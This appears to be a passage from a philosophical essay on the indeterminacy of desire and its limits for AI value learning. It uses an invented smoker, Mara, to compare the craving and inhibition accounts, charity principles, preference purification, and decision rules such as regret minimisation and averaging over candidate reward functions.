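This kind of charity excludes the anti-greedy decomposition, but it favours the greedy one, on which Mara wants to do exactly what she does. The indifferent decomposition does equally well, since no choice is worse than another for someone who doesn't care about anything. It technically satisfies Lewis's decision-theoretic rule, which allows any action that ties for the highest expected utility, but not the idea behind the rule, that a person's desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

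The scores of 4 and 6 are more troubling. If Mara smoked on six kinds of evening and refrained on four, the scores of the craving decomposition and its negative would swap, and we would have to conclude that she wants to smoke every evening. This standard determines the direction of her desire by counting her choices, which is a poor method for anyone who often gives in to temptation.

The negative of the craving decomposition is absurd because its planner deliberately picks the worse action on six kinds of evening, but the same reward function can go with a more sensible planner. Suppose Mara would like to smoke every evening and does so on four kinds, but on the other six a habit of self-denial left over from a strict upbringing stops her. On this inhibition account, her planner picks the better action on four kinds of evening and refrains on six regardless of what she wants, whereas on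 the craving account it picks the better action on six and smokes regardless on four. Neither planner deliberately picks the worse action, yet the two accounts disagree about what she wants on all ten kinds of evening. Excluding anti-rational planners therefore removes the most absurd rivals but doesn't settle whether she wants to stop.

Lewis himself thought that our everyday understanding of people credits them with only "a modicum of rationality" and leaves plenty of room for error. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) says that he is commonly misunderstood as asking for as much rationality as possible. Lewis's actual view helps the craving account, which is no longer worse than the greedy one just because it includes some lapses. But it also helps the inhibition account, so it doesn't settle which of those two is correct.

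A more powerful theory of rational choice may not solve this problem. Lewis and Davidson both hoped that interpreters could rely heavily on decision theory, but *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that every existing version fails in at least one of three ways: it leaves a person's beliefs underdetermined, demands more than any real person can meet, or relies on information that an interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts. Savage's theory, for example, requires a person to have preferences about acts that would produce the same result in every possible state of the world. The article points out that if she thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must compare acts whose results would be the same whether or not it did. An ordinary person may have desires without having any view about such acts.

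### Which desires make sense

Charity therefore has to constrain what people want, as well as how well they pursue it. Elliott divides Lewis's constraints into two groups. Principles of fit connect attitudes with what causes them and what they cause. For example, an intention to raise one's hand should usually make the hand go up. Lewis expected these principles to leave people's attitudes badly underdetermined, so he added principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who has lived the person's life. Tastes differ, but Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. He also ruled out a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

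Williams also thinks that consistency isn't enough. Suppose a child too young to talk sees a tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as believing that it is a lump of mud and wanting to eat mud, and her action would make sense. But that belief is a bad response to what she can see, and she has little reason to want to eat mud. On Williams's view, the correct interpretation also makes her responsive to good reasons, so we should interpret her as believing that there is a tomato and wanting to eat it.

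These constraints count heavily against the greedy decomposition of a person's whole life. Its reward function lists everything she does, including each misspelt word and each missed bus, and implies that she wanted all of it. Wanting all of that is more like the desire about Mondays than like anything people normally want. But the greedy decomposition meets the constraints quite well over Mara's ten kinds of evening, because wanting to smoke with friends and not alone isn't strange. The craving and inhibition accounts are also intelligible, so all three pass, although they have very different implications for how her family should treat her.

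The same difficulty came up in a discussion under Armstrong's post. One reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to reject any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but replied that there are a great many of them, many simpler than the one we would find reasonable, so singling that one out takes a huge amount of information.

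Finer constraints might still favour one of the three accounts of Mara. Lewis's interpreter knows Karl's whole physical history. An interpreter who knew Mara's could check whether she had a strict upbringing, and if she didn't, the inhibition account would lose most of its appeal. The third premise is therefore false of the extreme decompositions and unproved for the moderate ones. The theorem can't prove it, because it applies to all the decompositions alike. The case for indeterminacy has to rest on showing that the best accounts of Mara tie, and we could ask whether they do without knowing any theorems.

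### Added assumptions or part of what wanting is?

Armstrong and Mindermann treat their normative assumptions, which are constraints of the same kind, as priors that people share. An observer brings a prior to the evidence, and that prior may be wrong about a particular person.

Lewis instead thinks that the constraints partly define what beliefs and desires are, so nothing counts as someone's system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to them. On this view, the principle that people mostly pursue what they want helps define desire and isn't a guess about Mara. If some state reliably led her to turn cigarettes down, and a similar state did the same in everyone else, it would be very odd to call that state a desire to smoke.

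In a population of anti-greedy people, everyone longs all her life for the opposite of everything she does. If the constraints are only priors, such a population is possible but extremely unlikely, whereas if they partly define desire, it is impossible, because the supposed longings would have none of the effects that longings have. Lewis seems to be right about this case. His later view can still allow an individual exception, since it lets us interpret one person's brain states by the role that similar states play in other people.

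Other normative assumptions are harder to defend as definitions. The meaning of "want" doesn't settle whether a cigarette after a bad day at work is a lapse or a treat, and people who understand the word disagree. The assumption that excludes perverse planners may be part of what it is to have desires, but an interpreter who counts that cigarette as a lapse may be adding a judgement of her own. A programmer would have to build both assumptions into a machine, since observed behaviour doesn't supply either. But only the assumption that excludes perverse planners clearly helps to make it true that Mara wants one thing rather than another.

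Lewis knew that charity involves the interpreter's own standards. He imagines someone objecting that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair answer if everyone holds roughly the same opinion. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* objects that three people with different beliefs and desires will interpret the same woman charitably in three different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann relied on the same kind of disagreement when they argued for their conjecture.

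There are at least two ways to avoid making what Mara wants depend on who is asking. Byrne notes that an account based on ideal judgement needn't be relativist. If we define the ideal judge as an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, someone from a very different society who disagrees with that judge is mistaken. This works less well if idealised human beings would still disagree about Mara. Williams relies on facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, rather than anyone's opinion of them. If there are such facts, they could favour one account, but then what Mara wants depends partly on what she has good reason to want. This seems acceptable for tomatoes and mud, but less so for smoking, because a smoker can have excellent reasons to stop without wanting to.

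### Rescaling, reordering and reversing

Davidson's comparison with temperature makes this less worrying only for reward functions that differ just in their unit or zero. Elliott reports that Lewis made a similar comparison, and describes the principles of humanity as doing for beliefs and desires what the choice of a unit and a zero does for temperature. But the choice of a zero is a convention, so nobody is mistaken in using Fahrenheit, whereas someone who thinks that the child wants to eat mud is mistaken about the child.

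The comparison with temperature scales is weaker still for degrees of belief. In Jeffrey's theory, as explained earlier, we can multiply each probability P by 1 + cV, where V is how desirable the proposition is, without changing how the person ranks propositions. Suppose Mara gives a probability of 0.3 to getting a place at the clinic, which has a desirability of 1, and 0.35 to rain on Friday, which has a desirability of 0.2 because it might keep her friends at home. With c = 0.5, the probability of the place becomes 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and that of rain becomes 0.35 × 1.1 = 0.385. She thinks rain is more likely than the place on the first account and less likely on the second, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two kettles is hotter. So the existence of a conversion formula doesn't show that rival accounts agree.

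The sign flip also has a formula, which simply negates the planner and the reward function. But on one account Mara wants to stop smoking, and on the other she wants to smoke.

The analogy with thermometers can be extended to scales that run backwards, but this removes the disagreement about Mara's desires instead of showing that it is harmless. Anders Celsius's original scale gave hotter things lower numbers, with water boiling at 0 degrees and freezing at 100. We could likewise use lower numbers for the things Mara wants more, and a planner that picks the lowest number would then describe an ordinary, sensible woman. If the negative numbers are only a different notation, Mara wants to stop on both accounts, and an assistant that offers her cigarettes has misread the scale. If they mean that she wants to smoke, the accounts contradict each other and the analogy fails. Reversing the scale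 doesn't help at all with the craving and inhibition accounts, because their planners aren't negatives of each other and no change of notation turns one account into the other.

### What a policy leaves out

A policy also contains much less than the dispositions in the first premise. It includes Mara's saying "I want to stop", but only as an action, like lighting a match. Lewis's preferred method also starts by treating Karl's speech like the rest of his behaviour, and it works out his attitudes before it works out what his words mean. But the principle of truthfulness then requires Karl to have the attitudes of someone who normally tries to speak the truth. A planner and a reward function don't assign meanings to words, so nothing in the formal setting counts against a decomposition on which Mara has been lying to her mother for years.

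In the formal setting, the observer also starts with some interpretation, because the states and actions come with labels such as "an evening with friends" and "smokes". Lewis's interpreter starts with raw behaviour, so he knows that Karl's fingers moved along a certain path but not yet that Karl signed a cheque. Besides rival accounts of why Mara acts, an interpreter who started there could face rival accounts of what she is doing, which the theorems about rewards don't cover.

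But a decomposition isn't a complete account of a mind. The planner lumps Mara's beliefs together with her biases and habits, so we don't know what she believes about her lungs or her family. Someone who claims that two decompositions give equally good interpretations has to say what she believes under each, and those beliefs have to be reasonable given what she has seen and heard. Some decompositions that look like serious rivals may not meet this requirement.

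Feelings are missing as well. *Affect, desire and interpretation* (Williams, 2023) adds the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of experiences to the facts that determine what a person wants. It does this to explain how we can compare different people's desires, but the same addition could help with opposed rewards. Relief at finding the shop shut on a Friday would support the craving account of Mara, and disappointment would support the inhibition account.

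In a commentary on Williams's work, Chalmers notes that interpretivists can rule out rival interpretations more successfully if they can take some mental states for granted. Frank Ramsey did this when he used a person's preferences to define her degrees of belief. An interpreter could take feelings for granted in a similar way, but would then no longer be inferring desires from behaviour alone. Mara's feelings may also conflict, since she could be relieved on some Fridays and disappointed on others.

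## How the two kinds meet in a person with mixed dispositions

If Mara's feelings conflict as much as her actions do, a researcher fitting a reward function to her must decide how to model the conflict. There are at least three ways to do this, and they differ on whether there is a fact about what she wants.

### Noise, context or a gap

The most common approach is to treat the smaller group of her choices as errors. Researchers usually do this with the noisy rule described earlier, called softmax or Boltzmann rationality. If we pool Mara's ten kinds of evening, she refrains with probability 0.6 and smokes with probability 0.4. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so under this rule, with the noise set at 1, refraining is worth ln 1.5, or about 0.41, more to her than smoking.

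On this model she often makes mistakes, and her preference for refraining is weak compared with the noise. With ten times the noise, the same choices would imply a difference of about 4, so the researcher can't tell from her record whether she has a mild preference and chooses fairly consistently or has a strong preference and chooses erratically. Either way, the researcher assumes that she has one definite preference that is the same every evening.

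The researcher also assumes that her mistakes are random, although her friends can predict them. Under the pooled model, the probability of her exact pattern across the ten kinds of evening is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 1 in 840. Modelling each kind separately doesn't help, because she always smokes on some kinds, and no finite difference in value produces a probability of exactly 1. Evans and colleagues had a similar problem with the walker who ate twice at the donut shop and once at the café. When they left temptation out of their model, they had to treat one of the trips as noise, and the model's predictions of his later choices became very uncertain.

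Another researcher might give smoking a different reward on each kind of evening, such as 1 on the four when Mara smokes and −1 on the six when she refrains. On this model, she makes no mistakes. She wants cigarettes in some company and moods but not in others, as someone might want soup in winter and salad in summer. All of these wants are definite, and she definitely does not want to stop altogether.

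This model is plausible if the evenings differ in what a cigarette offers her. But if every difference in circumstances creates a new option, no choice can conflict with another. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that each option would then come up in only one situation, so we could learn little from past choices about what is good for a person. They suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision for her. A red car is still red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. By this test, the company of friends is part of what Mara chooses, because smoking with them is a different experience from smoking alone. An open packet on the table when she decides is only part of the context.

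Bernheim and Rangel also show how to model someone whose choices do vary with mere context. In their model, one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If we treat the kind of evening as context, neither smoking nor refraining ranks above the other for Mara, because she sometimes chooses each. But if she never smokes a cigar when she could have a cigarette or nothing, both of those still rank above the cigar.

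Leaving two options unranked is different from calling Mara indifferent between them. An indifferent smoker would refrain on all ten kinds of evening if we paid her a pound each time, but Mara would probably still smoke with her friends. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) describes someone choosing between a small flat near the countryside and a larger one with a shorter commute. If that person were exactly indifferent, any extra space in the larger flat would be enough for her to prefer it. But there may be a range of sizes for which her attitudes don't settle whether she should prefer it.

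Thoma thinks that a gap in the ranking can be the most accurate description of a person whose attitudes are vague or unsettled. Bernheim and Rangel define a person's welfare by her choices and not by any aims behind them, so on their approach a gap shows only that her choices conflict. They would therefore find a gap in Mara's ranking whether she is a borderline case or has a clear desire that something keeps overriding.

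### Two ordinary stories with opposite desires

The craving account gives her a clear desire of this sort to refrain every evening, and the inhibition account gives her one to smoke every evening. Reversing the signs of the rewards on one account produces the preference order on the other. But unlike the reversed account that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, the inhibition account doesn't require a perverse planner, since many people deny themselves things they would enjoy, just as many give in to cravings.

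Charity favours the craving account only slightly, because Mara acts on her preference in six cases out of ten on that account and in four on the inhibition account. If she refrained on nine kinds of evening and smoked on one, the figures would be nine and one, and the inhibition account would look far-fetched.

As a rough illustration, if an interpreter expects people to do what they prefer 60 per cent of the time, and treats the ten kinds of evening as independent tests, Mara's six-to-four record is 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely on the craving account as on the inhibition account. A nine-to-one record would be 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as likely. An interpreter who expects 80 per cent would get ratios of 16 and about 65,000 for the same two records. For him, even the six-to-four split is fairly good evidence for the craving account over the inhibition account, but he should be uneasy about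 both, since on neither account does Mara do what she prefers nearly 80 per cent of the time.

But the kinds of evening probably aren't independent. A single craving might explain why she smokes on four of them, and a strict upbringing could explain why she doesn't on the other six. Each account then has only one thing interfering with her desire, so the number of evenings matters less. A strict enough upbringing could even hold back a would-be smoker on nine kinds of evening out of ten. But we would want some other sign that she wished to smoke, because smoking on one kind of evening in ten is weak evidence for a desire that is supposed to last all week.

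The example suggests that rival interpretations are hardest to rule out when a person's dispositions are most mixed. If so, the two kinds of indeterminacy will tend to affect the same people. Mara's mixed dispositions make her a borderline case of wanting to stop, and they also provide some behaviour that fits each rival account of her real desire. This is an inference from one invented smoker, and no theorem establishes it. Rivals can also arise without any mixture. The tidied version of Mara refrains on all ten kinds of evening, but she might be doing it only for her family.

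Most of what Mara says and feels favours the craving account. She says she wants to stop, and she may feel wretched after a lapse. But someone who holds the inhibition account can reply that she is repeating what her parents taught her, and that the wretchedness is guilt about enjoying herself. If she smokes more after two glasses of wine, that also fits both accounts, because the wine may have weakened her resistance to a craving or loosened an inhibition.

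Precautions may be better evidence. Evans and colleagues also showed people a map of a walker taking a long route to the vegetarian café, where the direct route would have led him past a donut shop. People who had already seen signs that he liked the café rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation. If Mara walks home the long way to avoid the tobacconist, most of us would conclude that she wants to stop smoking. The detour could still come from a strict upbringing, but that explanation becomes less convincing the more planning she puts into not smoking.

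### Is there a true preference underneath?

Economists have a similar dispute about people in general. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at a median of $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low.

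Many behavioural economists respond by looking for the preferences people would have acted on if they had made no mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, describe these as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Critics and defenders call this approach preference purification.

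In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can describe the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside is supposed to reason, or why its preferences should be consistent.

They illustrate the objection with a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows everything about how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Even so, his reasoning may not settle which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, so he may choose exactly as Joe does. A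 theorist could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had held it all along.

Joe's choice between cake and fruit is trivial, while Mara has told everyone that she wants to stop, so the two cases may seem different. Infante and colleagues allow that a model of the mind as two competing systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. This supports the craving account if Mara really is trying to quit, but it doesn't show that she is.

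Self-control raises another difficulty for purification. Suppose Mara had complete self-control. On the craving account, she would refrain on all ten kinds of evening. On the inhibition account, what she would do depends on what self-control is. The power to hold back would stop her smoking altogether, while the power to do what she thinks best might free her from her upbringing and let her smoke every evening. We can't remove the imperfection until we know whether it is the craving or the inhibition, which is what we wanted to learn from the purified preference.

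Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification. The comparison is only partly fair. Bernheim and Rangel do allow economists to set aside some choices before ranking the options. According to Infante and colleagues, these are choices made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or to carry out what she wanted to do. But Bernheim and Rangel don't look for a true preference beneath a person's choices, and they leave options unranked when choices conflict.

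How smoking and refraining rank for Mara depends on which of her choices we set aside. If we discard the four kinds of evening when she smokes, on the ground that a craving impaired her, refraining ranks above smoking, but if we discard the other six, on the ground that an inhibition impaired her, the ranking reverses. Bernheim and Rangel find the same problem in a similar case, where someone chooses one thing in advance and the opposite when the moment comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and they would keep both choices and accept the ambiguity. On this point they are closer to Infante and colleagues than to the economists who look for a hidden preference.

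Purification may not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the guiding idea of purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this kind of view, the purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, whether or not she already has them.

Thoma replies that people can fulfil a duty to be consistent in more than one way. Even if rationality requires Mara to settle on a stable preference, she could meet the requirement by always refraining or by always smoking. Unless something in her present attitudes favours one, there may be no fact about which would serve her interests better. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for the inference that, because people ought to have precise preferences, we can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed those preferences.

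Thoma suspects that economists tend to fill such gaps with their own values, for example by assuming that people who buy sugary snacks would really prefer something healthier. The craving account is attractive for a similar reason. Most of us think Mara would be better off without cigarettes, so we readily believe that she wants to give them up. Lewis's principle of charity would let us use that judgment to work out what she wants, but Thoma would say that we are then measuring what is good for Mara rather than what she wants.

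Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for tidied-up preferences. An economist who studies where unemployed people live may have to assign each of them one home address, even though some have two and others none. The model needs this classification, but nobody thinks it shows where a man with two homes really lives. Mara faces a similar choice if a doctor's form has a single box for "wants to stop smoking". She could reasonably tick it to get an appointment, but the tick would be poor evidence that she had wanted to stop all along.

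### Neither story is the real one

A dispositionalist can reject both the craving account and the inhibition account, because on Schwitzgebel's view Mara has no hidden wish to stop or to smoke beyond her dispositions. Schwitzgebel describes a man, Tim, who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. We wouldn't normally suppose that Tim is stubborn all week but something suppresses it at weekends, or that he is compliant all week but something makes him stubborn on weekdays. Both accounts rely on this kind of supposition about Mara. Schwitzgebel adds that people with such mixed dispositions can merit both praise and criticism. Mara's family might admire her resolve on Monday and tease her about it on Friday, and be right both times.

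The comparison with Tim is imperfect, because people sometimes act against a desire they have, and they can often tell when they are doing so. A dispositionalist can accept that. If Mara fought every craving, took precautions against the next one and would gladly take a pill to be rid of them all, those dispositions would be part of her profile too. She would then come close to fitting the stereotype of someone who wants to stop, and the dispositionalist could agree that she does.

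Excuses are a more serious problem for this reply. If a craving excuses Mara's smoking on the four kinds of evening when she smokes, she fits the stereotype of wanting to stop and isn't a borderline case. If her upbringing excuses her not smoking on the other six, she fits the stereotype of wanting to smoke. So the dispositionalist must reject both excuses before he can call her a borderline case, and that means taking a position on the two accounts, which he hoped to avoid doing.

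Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the description less useful. If a friend uses "she wants to stop" to predict whether Mara will smoke, he will be wrong on four kinds of evening out of ten, and if he uses "she wants to smoke", he will be wrong on six. Neither description helps him much, so neither excuse is acceptable. If she refrained on nine kinds of evening, "she wants to stop" would mislead him on only one, and he could safely attribute that one to a craving. The nearly even split that makes it hard to choose between the two accounts is therefore also a reason to reject both.

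An interpretivist could treat the dispositionalist's description as a third interpretation, on which Mara has no settled desire that a craving or an inhibition could override. If this interpretation is better than the other two, there is no tie for best, and the only indeterminacy left is vagueness. It has the advantage of not requiring a constant desire that is hidden for much of the week. But her regret on Saturday morning counts against it, because that regret is hard to understand unless she failed to do something she wanted to do on Friday.

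## Which kind limits value learning more

Mara's family can go for years without deciding which description of her is best, but an assistant that controls the lock on her cigarette drawer has to lock it or leave it open on Friday evening. A borderline desire or a tie between interpretations can leave the assistant with no right answer. To see which limits value learning more, we can ask of each how far apart the candidate reward functions are, whether more data would bring them together, whether the learner could notice the problem, whether a cautious way of choosing would work, and what could legitimately settle the matter.

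### One evening and one drawer

On an evening when Mara would smoke, locking the drawer is worth w to her and leaving it open is worth 1 − w. If the assistant makes the worse choice, its regret is the difference between these two values.

Suppose first that Mara is a borderline case, and that the permitted sharpenings put w anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If the assistant locks the drawer and w is 0.4, it achieves 0.4 instead of a possible 0.6, so its regret is 0.2. Leaving the drawer open also gives a regret of 0.2 if w is 0.6. An assistant that tosses a coin gets 0.5 on average whatever w is, so its expected regret is never more than 0.1.

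Now suppose that the craving account and the inhibition account tie. The value of w is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Either choice risks a regret of 1, and a coin toss has an expected regret of 0.5. Finally, suppose the assistant assumes nothing about Mara and allows each option any reward from −1 to 1. The worst case is then a reward of 1 for the option it rejected and −1 for the one it chose.

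| Candidate rewards | Largest regret from locking or not locking | Largest expected regret from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpenings with w from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Craving and inhibition accounts, w = 1 or 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any rewards from −1 to 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last row meets the half-maximal bound exactly, since the coin toss has half the largest possible regret and nothing can guarantee less. The regret is also halved in the other rows, because every candidate has a counterpart with the two values swapped. If the candidates are lopsided, the best odds are uneven. With w from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, the assistant should lock the drawer two times in three, which limits its expected regret to about 0.13.

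We chose these ranges to make the arithmetic easy, and the range from vagueness need not be narrow. If one permitted sharpening gives all the weight to what Mara says and another gives it all to what she does on Fridays, w could run from 0 to 1, and vagueness would limit value learning as much as the tie between the two accounts does.

An assistant can also make a narrow range wide by insisting on a yes-or-no answer. Mara fits the stereotype of wanting to stop to degree 0.6, so she wants to stop if the cut-off is 0.58 and doesn't if it is 0.63. An assistant that treats the first verdict as w = 1 and the second as w = 0 turns a small disagreement about a word into the largest possible disagreement about the drawer. The narrow range makes sense only if w depends on Mara's profile, including how much she would enjoy the cigarette and how wretched she would feel on Saturday. Moving the cut-off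 doesn't change that profile, but moving from the craving account to the inhibition account changes what her enjoyment and wretchedness count for, so the wide gap between those accounts isn't just a result of how the assistant converts verdicts into values of w.

### More evenings, and signs of trouble

More data can help with a borderline desire up to a point. After ten evenings, the assistant may not know whether Mara fits the stereotype to degree 0.4 or 0.8, but after a thousand it may know that the degree is about 0.6. That narrows the range of w, but only to the values the sharpenings leave open.

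*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two sets of preferences predict the same behaviour, no observation can change their relative probability. An assistant that starts nine times as confident in the craving account as in the inhibition account will still be nine times as confident after observing ten years of Fridays, if both accounts predict the same behaviour on each one.

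A different kind of evidence can sometimes break the tie. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) re-examines a model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. The owners' choices don't reveal what it costs them to switch a field from one use to another, so the model's designer had assumed that some of these costs were zero. The paper adds data on farmland sale prices, assuming that a price reflects everything the owner expects to gain from the land in future. It then tests the assumption of zero costs and rejects it. The test requires further assumptions about the land market, and there is no comparable price for Mara's evenings. Evidence about her upbringing might play a similar part, since a relaxed upbringing would count against the inhibition account.

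The learner is also more likely to notice a borderline desire. Mara's behaviour depends on the kind of evening. If the assistant fits one fixed preference plus random noise, its predictions will be badly wrong when it checks them separately for each kind of evening. These errors show that the model is wrong, but not whether her desire is borderline or something keeps overriding a clear one. If the assistant checks only the total number of cigarettes, it will mistake the variation for noise.

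An assistant that has adopted the craving account gets no such warning when the inhibition account fits equally well, because it makes no prediction errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that a wrong model of someone's rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. For this reason, they think it is sometimes better to stay close to agnostic. The designers can look for the problem by fitting the same behaviour with two different planners and comparing the resulting advice. For Mara, one version would lock the drawer and the other would leave it open. But this method finds only rival accounts that somebody has thought of.

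### Choosing with several reward functions

If the assistant knows that several reward functions are still possible, it could act only where they all agree and otherwise do nothing. This works well for much ordinary help. If Mara drops a lit cigarette on the sofa, putting it out is best on the craving account, the inhibition account and every sharpening. The rule doesn't settle what to do about the drawer, and doing nothing isn't neutral there, since an open drawer is one of the two disputed options. And if the assistant assumes nothing about Mara, it can never act under this rule, because for every reward function on which putting out the fire is better, there is an opposite one on which it is worse.

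A less demanding rule is to avoid dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every candidate reward function and better on at least one. Locking the drawer quietly dominates locking it and waking Mara at three in the morning to tell her, provided that on both accounts she prefers not to be woken. The rule excludes foolish ways of carrying out each plan but doesn't determine which plan to choose. Without any assumptions, it excludes nothing, for the same reason that an agent following the first rule never acts.

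The assistant could instead minimise its maximum regret, as it did by tossing a coin. This rule is most useful when a compromise is available. Suppose a timer could hold the drawer shut for twenty minutes, and this would be worth 0.7 on both accounts, because some cravings pass in that time and a woman who wants to smoke doesn't much mind the wait. Its regret is 0.3 on either account, compared with 0.5 for the coin. The rule's weakness is that a single extreme account can determine the choice. If the assistant includes one far-fetched account on which a locked drawer is a catastrophe worth −100, it will hardly ever lock the drawer, even if every other account strongly favours locking it.

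A related rule ranks each option by its worst value instead of its worst regret. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), which discusses this rule for choices between treatments, it can be conservative and may fail to give a recommendation, especially when there are many treatments. In Mara's case, the rule gives no recommendation if the only choices are to lock the drawer or leave it open, because both have a worst value of 0 on the two accounts and 0.4 on the sharpenings.

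Averaging almost always gives an answer. If the craving account has a weight of 0.55 and the inhibition account 0.45, locking the drawer is worth 0.55 on average and leaving it open 0.45, so the assistant locks it. But the weights are hard to interpret. When the assistant just doesn't know which account is true, they are the probabilities that each one is. If there is no fact about which account is true, they must be something else, such as a measure of how much influence each account deserves. Weights on sharpenings also need some interpretation other than probability of truth.

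The assistant's choice also depends on the units of reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the size of a person's rewards can't be separated from the amount of noise in her behaviour by observing her choices. If only the inhibition account's rewards were doubled, leaving the drawer open would be worth 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 on average, against 0.55 for locking it, and the assistant's choice would reverse. Minimising regret has the same problem, because it also compares amounts from different reward functions. Unanimity and dominance avoid it by comparing options only within each reward function, but neither rule settles whether to lock the drawer.

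Averaging values or comparing regrets is easier to defend across sharpenings of a single desire. The sharpenings have a common unit because they share one account of what Mara enjoys and regrets. If their values range from 0.4 to 0.6, a bad choice of weights produces an error of at most 0.2. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), recommends representing incomplete preferences by intervals or by several numbers at once, which suits this kind of case. An interval from 0 to 1 would record the two accounts just as accurately, but it wouldn't help anyone decide about the drawer.

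### What an assistant can know without knowing the reward

Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to choose among reward functions, because all those that fit the data lead to the same prediction. Economists call such a prediction "identified". Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that predictions of what someone will do after losing an option are identified, as long as the remaining options keep the same rewards and consequences.

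Suppose that on a certain kind of evening Mara refrains half the time, smokes 30 per cent of the time and vapes 20 per cent of the time. If she runs out of cigarettes on one such evening, the standard noisy rule implies that the lost 30 per cent is split between the other two options in proportion to their probabilities. She will then refrain with probability 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 per cent, and vape with probability 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 per cent. The assistant can predict this without knowing whether she dislikes the taste of cigarettes, the cough or the cost.

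We can also still make some judgements about what is good for her. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that if a person follows the noisy rule, we can work out how much better one policy is for her than another, even when we can't work out her reward function. The reward functions that fit her behaviour differ only by shaping, which doesn't change the differences in value between policies.

The cough account and the tonight-only account, for example, both make refraining worth 1 more than smoking, so the assistant doesn't need to know which account is right to conclude that Mara is better off refraining that evening. The result holds only while the discount factor and the consequences of each action stay the same, so it no longer applies once she can buy the lozenge.

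Predicting behaviour isn't always enough to judge its effects on welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. It pays 9 to enter and 5.5 in each period it stays, and recovers 10 when it leaves. Its choices don't reveal all three numbers, so a researcher has to assume a value for one of them, often zero. Whichever number the researcher fixes, the resulting model fits the firm's behaviour perfectly. The table shows what happens when demand is high and the government offers a firm outside the market either a flat subsidy of 0.9 or a 10 per cent cut in its entry cost.

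| | True costs | Model with exit value set to 0 | Model with running cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Firm's gain from the flat subsidy | 5.42 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
| Firm's gain from the 10 per cent cut | 5.42 | −0.29 | 88.26 |

The two policies are in fact identical, since 10 per cent of 9 is 0.9. All three models predict the same effect for the flat subsidy, but their predictions for the percentage cut differ widely because its effect depends on the size of the entry cost, which can't be inferred from the firm's behaviour. In the first model, the cut makes the firm worse off because the entry cost is negative and the cut makes it less negative.

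For Mara, the corresponding distinction is between paying her a pound for each evening without a cigarette and giving her a patch that removes a third of any discomfort she feels from not smoking. Under the noisy rule, the assistant can work out the effect of the payment if it knows how much she values a pound. To work out the effect of the patch, it has to know how much discomfort she would feel without it.

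When the answer isn't unique, the assistant may still be able to put limits on it. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, show how to calculate the lowest and highest welfare effects that fit the data. If w were between 0.55 and 0.75, locking the drawer would be worth between 0.1 and 0.5 more than leaving it open, and the assistant could lock it without settling anything further. *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (2019) cautions that a set of possible answers can be too large to be much use in practice. For the drawer, the difference runs from −0.2 to 0.2 on the sharpenings, and is −1 on one account and 1 on the other, so neither set shows which option is better.

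These results make value learning look more promising than the earlier theorems did, but they assume a particular kind of planner. They apply to someone who follows the noisy rule or otherwise acts optimally given influences that the observer can't see. On the craving account, Mara does neither. Reversing both her reward function and her planner leaves her behaviour the same but changes the sign of every welfare comparison. The results therefore help us choose between reward functions once we have an account of how Mara acts, but they do little to help us choose that account.

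### The case for each answer

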